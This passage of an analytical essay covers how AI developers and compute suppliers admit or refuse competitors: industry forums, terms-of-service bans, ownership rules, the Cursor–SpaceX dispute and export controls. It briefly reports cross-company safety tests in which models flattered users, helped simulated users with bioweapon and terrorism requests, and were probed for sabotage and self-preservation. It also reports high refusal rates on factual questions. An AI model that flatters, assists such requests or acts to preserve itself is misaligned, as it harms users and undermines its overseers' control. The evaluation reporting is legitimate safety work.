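What the companies share therefore seems to depend more on whether someone broke their terms of service than on how dangerous the copying is. The safety argument could still hold, since distillation could spread dangerous skills, but this pattern suggests a narrower rule. Members could limit the exchange to campaigns that extract capabilities of concern, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and each company could deal with ordinary copying through its own lawyers. This would also better fit the stated purpose of the March 2025 agreement.

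For now the companies share only limited information about distillation, because they are unsure how much they can share under competition law. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on this and on export controls. He also urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones. He has an interest in this advice because he heads one of those channels, but he may be right that trust takes time to build.

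### Would xAI or DeepSeek qualify?

Neither xAI nor DeepSeek belongs to the Forum. Its published conditions don't refer to nationality or distillation, so both companies could in theory apply.

xAI would probably pass the capability test. In Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it is one of five major American frontier developers, a list that leaves out Amazon and Meta even though both are members of the Forum. xAI also published a risk-management framework in August 2025, which should satisfy the condition about acknowledging risk.

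xAI's support for outside evaluation has grown. In May 2026 it agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examine its models before public release. In December its owner, SpaceX, and the other signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. xAI must also show support for independent studies of AI's effects on society. Neither agreement provides for such studies, so the board would have to decide whether the agreements are enough.

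The safety-review condition is harder to judge. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 but didn't publish the accompanying safety documentation until August. One board member could conclude that xAI tests its models properly but writes up the results late, and another that its reviewers had no real chance to stop the launch. The public facts fit both views, so the board would need to see xAI's internal records or rely on the company's own account.

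Even the capability test could require judgement in DeepSeek's case. Suppose its newest model beats every year-old competing model at mathematics and coding but loses to one of them at finding software vulnerabilities. The Forum compares models on "a range of" benchmarks or on assessments of dangerous capabilities but doesn't explain how to combine mixed results, so DeepSeek and a hostile board could each choose the tests that support their case.

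DeepSeek would also need to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk. Its 2025 paper in *Nature* on the R1 model included safety tests, but results for one model don't show what the company would do if a later model proved dangerous.

The larger obstacle for DeepSeek is the accusation that it has distilled American models. None of the Forum's published conditions bars a developer for this, but the Forum looks for "a proven commitment to AI safety and security", and its board could easily decide that a developer accused of distillation lacks one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have publicly accused DeepSeek, are both represented on the board, and the Forum has not published a rule excluding them from the decision.

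If DeepSeek did join, it might receive the indicators that other members use to detect its accounts. The Forum could avoid this by including DeepSeek when members exchange information about vulnerabilities, but not about threats. DeepSeek's users would then benefit from fixes for known jailbreaks, though details of how a jailbreak works could also help someone attack an American model. Export controls might also forbid some of the sharing.

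A vague condition such as "proven commitment" also lets a board hide its reason for rejecting an applicant. Members could reject DeepSeek because it is Chinese and describe the decision as a judgement about safety. A rule that openly barred Chinese companies would look harsher, but DeepSeek would know that publishing better guidelines could not help it get in. If the members care about conduct, they should tell a rejected applicant in writing why it was rejected and what to change.

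### Two developers testing each other's models

Two developers can avoid these problems by dealing directly with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in early summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results that August.

Each company tested the other's models through its API, without receiving the weights. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, because these would have interfered with testing how the model itself behaves. Relaxing them gives a competitor more access than an ordinary customer gets.

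Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with dangerous requests, sabotage a task or act to preserve themselves. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with requests about biological weapons, drug synthesis and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, flattered users to some degree. Overall, Anthropic judged o3 to be as well behaved as its Claude models, or better.

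In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. This difference is more a trade-off than a flaw, because a customer might prefer either kind of model.

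The companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, since each knew its own models better than the other's. The scenarios were also artificial, and the tests came too early to include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Still, a developer that designs both a model and its tests can overlook the same problem in both. Anthropic's tests gave OpenAI a check that its own staff could not have provided, and publishing the results let other developers learn from them.

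OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need conditions of entry, because each had only one partner to assess. Either could also withdraw if the other misused its access, and both would then lose something. But a third developer had no way to apply, however careful it was. A pair also has to agree on how test data can be used, since answers collected in a safety test could help train a competing model. The two companies later discussed a contract that would require the tester to keep none of the data.

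### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have a larger role than the Forum. It grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Any claim that the body has already launched is unconfirmed.

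*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the Authority's intended work. The Authority would support outside tests, set rules for incident reports and auditors, and clarify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made. That could make a promise to "work toward" a goal specific enough for an auditor to check. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources to keep up.

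The founders have not settled who may join or what the Authority could do to a company that breaks its rules. Stan notes that the reports don't set out any enforcement powers. The Authority would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

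A capable model helps a company qualify for confidential findings in the Forum, but under the Authority it would bring tests and reporting duties, so a company might prefer to fall just below the threshold for a frontier developer. It is unclear how the Authority could apply its standards to a developer that refused to join. Meta may well refuse, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed an earlier plan for a body with government backing.

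The schedule also creates a problem for audits. The signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but the Authority may not launch until early 2027. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then have chosen their auditors before their own Authority had decided what qualifications an auditor needs.

Other developers fear that the founders will write the rules to suit themselves. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding who may help write them. People in the industry have raised a similar concern about open-model developers. The founders could answer part of this criticism by giving smaller developers and independent experts votes on the benchmarks. Otherwise, the largest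 companies could decide which tests customers expect smaller competitors such as Cohere to pass.

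## Refusing a competitor access to models

A developer can refuse a competitor access to its own models without a group's vote, by writing the exclusion into its terms of sale. Most customers accept these terms when they open an account. Larger customers negotiate their own contracts, which can contain further grounds for refusal.

### Bans on building competing products

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid business customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI, Google and xAI have similar bans, but the four companies differ on what counts as competing.

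| Developer | What a business customer may not do | Does the ban cover a rival coding tool that contains no new model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions | No |
| Google (Gemini API) | Use the service to develop competing models | No |
| Anthropic | Build any competing product or service | Yes, on a literal reading |
| xAI | Use the service to help develop any similar or competing product | Yes, on a literal reading |

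Anthropic's terms allow customers to power their products with Claude but forbid using it to build a competing product. The difference matters to companies such as Cursor, whose coding tool runs on models from several developers and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Under one reading that reconciles the two rules, Cursor could offer Claude to its users but not use it to write Cursor's own code, though Anthropic probably did not intend that. In practice, Anthropic decides which competitors to tolerate, and it has supplied Cursor for years. If many good customers are technically in breach, they can learn little from the ban about how to behave, and Anthropic can cite it to suspend any of them.

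Anthropic's consumer terms are even broader, because they treat training "any" AI model as a competing use. Read literally, they forbid a student from training a small spam filter on Claude's answers.

Anthropic can end any standard contract with 30 days' notice, without giving a reason. The ban mainly lets it act sooner, because it can suspend a business customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the ban.

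The ban adds less to the damages Anthropic could recover afterwards. The commercial terms exclude claims for lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a competitor paid $2 million for Claude's answers and used them to train a model that took $100 million of sales from Anthropic, it would owe at most $2 million under the cap. The law may allow an arbitrator to set the cap aside if a party has acted fraudulently. Anthropic could also seek an order to stop the conduct. A well-funded competitor would probably worry more about losing access to Claude than about paying damages.

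### Anthropic's majority-ownership rule

A developer can also refuse customers by location, as Anthropic does with China. Some Chinese companies got round its ban by opening accounts through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates.

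Anthropic's main reason was security. The authorities in a country such as China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may struggle to resist. The subsidiary might also use Claude to build applications that end up serving an adversary's armed forces. Anthropic also worried that such companies would distil Claude and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This concern is commercial as well as strategic, since Anthropic is one of the companies they would compete with.

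Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the block the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's terms already barred use there, but the new rule also considered who owned the customer. An Anthropic executive expected it to cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Anthropic was willing to lose that much, so it probably believes its own security argument, though it also gains if fewer competitors can learn from Claude.

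The announcement covers organisations whose ownership structure subjects them to control from an unsupported region. This "includes" any entity more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such regions.

The numerical test is simple when a Chinese company owns 60% of a subsidiary, but ownership often runs through several companies. Suppose a parent company headquartered in China owns 60% of company A in Singapore, and A owns 60% of company B in Germany. The rule clearly bars A. The result for B depends on how one counts:

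- **Multiplying the shares:** 60% of 60% is 36%. The parent owns less than half of B, so B can buy access to Claude.
- **Following control:** The parent can outvote everyone else in A, so it decides how A votes in B. A can outvote everyone else in B. The parent therefore controls B, and the rule bars it.

Multiplying the shares shows roughly how much of B's profit belongs to the parent. Anthropic is worried about who can give B orders, so following control fits its reasons better and is also harder to evade. If B owned 60% of a fourth company, the parent's multiplied share of that company would be only 21.6%, and a few more layers would reduce it almost to nothing, even though the parent could still give orders to every company in the chain.

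The general test settles B's case, because a chain of majority holdings normally gives the parent control. The numerical test alone isn't enough, since Anthropic doesn't explain how to count indirect ownership.

The rule is less clear when two barred companies each own 30% of company C. Together they hold 60%, but neither has a majority. The announcement refers to ownership by "companies", which suggests adding the holdings and barring C, but the plural could also simply reflect that the sentence describes many entities with many owners. The general test would bar C if its two owners voted together or took instructions from the same government. If they came from different unsupported countries and regularly voted against each other, it would be hard to argue that either country controlled C.

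The numerical test also counts only companies as owners. If one person in Beijing owned all of a Singapore start-up, Anthropic would have to rely on the general test to refuse it. Someone drafting a similar rule could avoid most of these disputes by adding two sentences. The first would add up all holdings from barred regions, whether the owners are companies, funds, governments or people. The second would treat all shares held by a majority-owned company as its parent's. Governments that restrict chip exports by ownership face the same problem.

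Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, so Anthropic can ask about their shareholders. But the answers may be of little use if a customer's majority owner hides behind a nominee, a person or company that holds shares for somebody else.

### Change of control and the Cursor case

A customer's owner can also change after the contract begins. When one company buys another's shares, the acquired company usually remains the same legal entity and keeps its contracts, so a supplier may end up selling to a company whose new owner it would have refused. A change-of-control clause lets the supplier end the contract if control of the customer changes. Anthropic has little need for one in its standard terms, which let it leave with 30 days' notice, but a negotiated contract may be harder to end.

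OpenAI had such a clause in its contract with Cursor. Cursor partnered with SpaceX in April 2026 under a deal that let SpaceX buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion or pay $10 billion instead, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere in June. It wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and products from Microsoft and Google, Fortune (2026) reported. The purchase closed on 14 August.

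Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed shutting off access on 12 November and described this as the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would keep the existing models until then but would not get new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model.

The date was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. That suggests the clause gave OpenAI 90 days to leave, but the text of the clause is not public.

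OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because of its experience with Musk's companies. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) recounts that OpenAI also pointed to Musk's court testimony earlier in 2026, in which he admitted that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI added that it had a "new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

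Cursor stood to lose access because of its owner and that owner's past breaches, which Cursor could do nothing about. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of any breach. It praised Cursor's team and described nearly four years of working together.

Musk replied, "I couldn't care less" (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, was more conciliatory, writing in a post that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and was talking to OpenAI about a solution (reproduced in The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at only about 5%.

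Within hours, one of Anthropic's co-founders promised more compute to support Claude in Cursor. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Cursor in coding tools, so competition alone can't explain why only OpenAI left. Anthropic was renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre at the time and had an obvious reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX.

Cursor's users could still have reached OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) says they could connect their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent tasks, though not for autocomplete or background agents. They could also use Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. This weakens OpenAI's explanation a little, because some of its models' answers would still have passed through software that SpaceX owned. But OpenAI could have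 limited each user's account separately, which would have made large-scale copying harder.

Cursor's users had no say in OpenAI's decision to stop supplying its models. The EU has rules that help customers switch cloud providers, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that they protect customers who choose to leave and don't help those whose provider cuts them off. It is also unclear whether the rules cover access to a model through an API.

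OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had planned to withhold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI attributed the agreement to technical progress by both teams and stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

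SpaceX still had the same owner and the same record of broken contracts, so neither can have ruled out access entirely. Perhaps OpenAI needed safeguards that did not exist in August, such as a technical way to stop SpaceX collecting its models' answers. Or it may have used the deadline to get a better price. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI never published the protections it wanted or got. If the August notice had listed OpenAI's conditions, SpaceX would have known how to keep access, and developers could have judged in November whether OpenAI had a reason to extend the deadline.

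### How Anthropic cut off Windsurf and OpenAI

Anthropic acted much faster in a similar case in 2025. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep it for long-term customers.

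Windsurf's users lost most of their direct access to Claude for several weeks because OpenAI was rumoured to be buying the company. OpenAI's deal collapsed in July, and Windsurf's users got Claude back after Cognition, another coding company, bought it.

A supplier has some reason to refuse access before a purchase closes. Windsurf's records could have shown OpenAI which tasks developers gave to Claude and where it failed. But a supplier can protect that information by contract while it waits. If it refuses customers because of a rumour, a competitor could damage any start-up just by telling the press it was considering a purchase. A fair clause would take effect only when the parties signed a binding agreement or completed the purchase, and would give the start-up's customers time to adjust. OpenAI met both conditions with Cursor.

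In its second cut-off, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude because of OpenAI's conduct, Wired reported on 1 August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that developers routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety. It called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

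Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety. A test that shows where Claude writes better code helps OpenAI build a competing product, even if OpenAI doesn't train on Claude's answers. A test of how Claude responds to someone describing self-harm could make ChatGPT safer, and perhaps also more attractive to customers. Anthropic's ban on building a competing product makes no exception for safety testing, so the terms don't help to distinguish safety testing from product development.

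### An exception for safety testing

When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models, it told Wired that OpenAI would keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception was quite generous, since benchmarking can include tests of coding and other commercial skills. But Anthropic did not publicly explain how it would work, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had usable access afterwards. The two companies' joint safety tests don't show whether it did, because they were run before the cut-off.

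An exception needs more detail than a spokesperson's statement if a competitor is going to rely on it. An invented clause might read:

> The provider will give a competitor's named safety team API access to every model it sells, at the usual price. The team may test for dangerous capabilities, misuse and safeguard failures, and may publish what it finds. It may not train any model on the models' answers or pass them to product staff, and it must delete them 90 days after publication. The provider may suspend the team's access only for breaking this clause, and must give reasons in writing.

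The first sentence prevents a provider from formally keeping the exception while withholding its newest model, which is usually the one most worth testing. It also rules out prices that no tester could pay. Limiting access to a named team keeps engineers building a rival product from using the same account.

The tester needs the right to publish because otherwise the provider could allow tests and suppress bad results. The tester may need to report a vulnerability privately first, so the clause should probably set a date by which the provider must fix the flaw or allow publication. The tester has to keep the answers for a while so that others can check its work, but the longer it keeps them, the more easily they could end up in a training set.

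The rules on suspension matter most. A safety team's thousands of jailbreak attempts look much like an attack and could easily trigger Anthropic's standard right to suspend an account. Unless Anthropic can suspend the team only on narrower grounds, a commercial dispute between the two developers could end the safety tests as well.

Even this clause would not allow every useful test, because the provider could keep its filters in place. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed theirs for each other in 2025, but few providers would promise that to every competitor in advance.

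### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

A developer can also sell most of its models widely and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for customers it has approved. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and created Project Glasswing to give access to about a dozen named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

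The named partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop competing models. Much of the world also depends on their cloud services, browsers and operating systems, so a flaw in that software could harm far more people than a flaw in a chatbot. Anthropic evidently chose partners for their role in protecting such software and accepted competitors that had that role.

Anthropic named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners, but not OpenAI, Meta or xAI. It did not name every organisation, so those three may still have been included. If OpenAI and xAI were left out, the reason may be that they maintain less of the software that other companies rely on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but also supply it with compute. Including a competitor that is not a supplier would be better evidence that Anthropic admits competitors on safety grounds alone.

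A competitor admitted to a vetted programme could use the model's output to train its own models. Google's security engineers might use Mythos Preview to check the Chrome browser, which is what the project is for. But if engineers working on Gemini used the same account to collect examples of working attacks, they would have excellent training data for one of the most dangerous skills a model can learn. The developer running the programme therefore has to approve the team and the purpose as well as the company.

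OpenAI relies more on checking identity. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme it opened in February 2026, individual security researchers verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI plans to use a similar programme, Daybreak, to give more defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Identity checks can keep out anonymous criminals, but they don't settle whether to admit a known competitor, and it is unclear whether a competing developer's security team could join.

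Separate levels of access may make it easier for a developer to supply a competitor. OpenAI can offer Astra in SpaceX's coding tool while withholding the model's most advanced hacking skills from the tool's users. If Astra came in only one version, OpenAI would have to either include those skills or refuse SpaceX the model.

### User limits in open-weight licences

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still set conditions in the licence, as Meta has done with its Llama models, first released in 2023. Under the licence for Llama 2 and later versions, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the version needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason.

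Very few companies have enough users to exceed the limit, and most of them compete with Meta in some way, although none is named. Google would need permission to use Llama in its search engine, but a small developer that wanted to build a better model than Meta's could download the weights freely. Meta seems to have been more concerned about giving other large technology companies a free model than about who might build the next frontier model.

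The user count is taken on the day Meta releases a version, so a start-up with 10 million users that day may keep using that version even if it later reaches a billion. It would then need permission for the next version, but Meta can't take away the one it has already built its product on. Few of the other tools for refusing access give customers this much security.

Some licences place extra conditions on large companies without letting the developer refuse them access. The licence for Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in their product. A competitor can meet this condition without asking Moonshot's permission.

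Meta's limit does not screen users for safety. A criminal group with twelve members meets it, while a large company with strict safeguards does not. The limit works because giant companies have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. A developer that wants to keep dangerous capabilities from small, careless users has to withhold the weights.

### Should developers be free to choose their customers?

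The usual argument for letting a developer refuse competitors is that a company should not have to help a competitor defeat it. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive. If Anthropic had to sell Claude to everyone, including companies that wanted to copy it, it might offer weaker models through its API or stop selling access. Someone would also have to set the price and divide scarce compute among competitors. Competition law generally leaves a company freer to refuse on its own than to agree with its rivals to refuse.

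Refusal by one developer often does little harm. About 95% of Cursor's traffic, for example, already went to other models, and Anthropic offered within hours to supply more. A supplier that drops customers over a petty quarrel will lose them to competitors. But this only holds when customers have an alternative. If only one or two models can find a certain kind of software flaw, an organisation that both developers turn away has to leave the flaw in place, where an attacker could find it.

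Developers can also use safety reasons to hide commercial ones. Few outsiders can check a claim that a customer is too risky, and a developer gains sympathy by making it. Anthropic cites both espionage and competition as reasons for its ownership rule, and the rule would be the same whichever mattered more. OpenAI refused to supply Astra to Cursor, citing its accountability for the model, then supplied it three months later under undisclosed terms.

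Comparing how a developer treats similar customers is one way to separate the motives. If OpenAI refused Astra to a competitor because it feared misuse, it should also refuse any other company with the same weaknesses and history, even one that sells no rival product. Anthropic's ownership rule does fairly well on this test because it bars Chinese-owned hospitals and banks as well as Chinese AI developers. Its ban on competing products does badly because it applies only to competitors, however careful or careless a customer is.

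This comparison needs information that developers rarely publish, such as which other customers broke their terms and kept their accounts. A written reason would at least let the customer respond, even if the reason was purely commercial. Kaplan made it clear that Anthropic did not want to sell Claude to OpenAI, so Windsurf knew that OpenAI's planned purchase of it was the obstacle. Windsurf regained access after the purchase fell through.

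## Refusing a developer access to compute

A developer that loses a data centre may have nowhere to train its next model or run its current one, whereas a company that loses access to one developer's model can often switch to another's.

Chip makers, cloud companies, developers with spare capacity and governments can refuse to give a developer compute. In June 2025 the chip maker Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, on its "no sell" list. The US Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed a month earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced chips to China. Nvidia's refusal could stop new orders but not recover chips Megaspeed already had.

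A company that rents out its own chips has more power over a developer, because it can take back chips the developer is already using. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent out chips this way. A government can forbid any of them to supply a developer.

### Renting from a competitor

SpaceX at first seemed to be keeping its newer data centre, Colossus 2, for itself. Its filings soon showed that Anthropic was renting part of it, as well as Colossus 1, for a total of $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares those filings with the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. By then Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity.

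The terms for ending the deal also changed. Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. The October terms keep the 90-day notice period, but neither company can give notice until a fixed period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore take back the first block of capacity in about April 2027.

Google rents compute from SpaceX too, although it has its own data centres and chips. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) takes the price and notice period from a SpaceX filing. OpenAI has rented compute from Google since 2025, even though ChatGPT competes directly with Gemini.

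Anthropic's contracts with the large cloud companies last longer. *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives Amazon's terms, and *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) gives Google's. The Microsoft figure comes from a draft of the prospectus, which the Wall Street Journal saw and thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. According to the draft, Anthropic must pay all three companies "regardless of actual usage".

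| Tenant and landlord | Size and length | Terms for leaving or paying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice after the fixed periods |
| Google, from SpaceX | $920 million a month | Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 |
| Anthropic, from Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
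| Anthropic, from Google | Up to $114.5 billion, through 2033 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Anthropic, from Microsoft | $31 billion | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |

These deals are poor evidence that the companies trust one another on safety. Axios noted that Musk called Anthropic "evil" about three months before he rented it a data centre. He said he changed his mind after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff and learning how they try to make Claude good for humanity. That may be true, but SpaceX also had capacity it could not easily use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and the rent gave it revenue to show investors.

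The deals show that developers can criticise each other's safety and still cooperate when both sides gain. But a company that leases out compute can also stop cooperating for commercial reasons. Musk said in May that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very scarce, though he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" (Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*).

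### US rules based on name, ownership and headquarters

The US government can limit a developer's access to controlled goods by adding it to the Entity List. In January 2025 it added Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, and several subsidiaries, saying that the company's AI research helped modernise China's armed forces. The company said the decision had no factual basis. The July 2026 threat to list companies that distil American models adds little in Z.AI's case, because it is already on the list.

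A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

A list of names is also easy to evade. Previously, the restrictions did not cover an unlisted subsidiary, even if a listed company owned all of it. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed companies hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

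The Affiliates Rule adds listed companies' holdings together, so it covers a Malaysian firm if two listed companies own 30% and 20% of it, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. But it doesn't automatically cover a firm in which a listed company owns 40% and appoints most of the board, because it is based on ownership, not control. Anthropic's majority-ownership rule could cover such a firm because it includes a separate test for control. The Affiliates Rule also doesn't cover US companies, whoever owns them.

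BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce under which China suspended its own limits on rare earth exports. A subsidiary's access to American goods may therefore depend on trade talks it cannot influence.

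The suspension matters less for the most advanced AI chips, because a separate rule already covers them. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China or to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). This rule applies to a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary even if the subsidiary has no listed owner.

Until November 2026, however, a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in a data centre outside China, because the export rules did not cover remote use. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closed part of this gap, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

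Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while Colossus 1 has nearly 300 times as many chips.

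A Chinese developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 500 chips in each of four data centres. If the sites share the work of training one model, the rule counts them together, and the developer exceeds the limit. The developer may stay under the limit if the sites are separate and run unrelated jobs. Hiring another company to do the training doesn't get around the rule, because it also covers customers that train models for Chinese companies (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

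The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre may need authorisation if it later starts providing this much compute to a Chinese company. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before it ships anything.

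Like Anthropic's regional rule, these tests depend on a company's status, not on how safely it behaves. BIS will review data-centre licence applications case by case, so an applicant could perhaps point to its safeguards, but it wouldn't know in advance which ones would be enough.

### Making compute conditional on safety

In posts quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Musk said SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make AI good for humanity. He also reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

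Other companies that rent out compute may have safety conditions in unpublished contracts. Cloud companies also have general acceptable-use rules, which can let them suspend a customer for some kinds of harmful activity. But a customer can't tell from Musk's posts what it must do to keep its compute. Suppose a criminal uses Claude to hack into a hospital. Musk did not specify whether that counts as an action by Anthropic's AI, how much capacity Anthropic would lose, or how it could get the capacity back. Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what harms humanity.

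In its October prospectus, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. By then, SpaceX had agreed to rent Anthropic more compute. Either SpaceX did not think such incidents met Musk's condition, or it had other reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer.

From early 2027 SpaceX will barely need a safety condition, because it can end the contract for any reason with 90 days' notice. The condition could make a difference if it let SpaceX act sooner. It could also give SpaceX an excuse to break the contract if another customer offered a higher price.

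A landlord that wants a real safety condition faces three obstacles:

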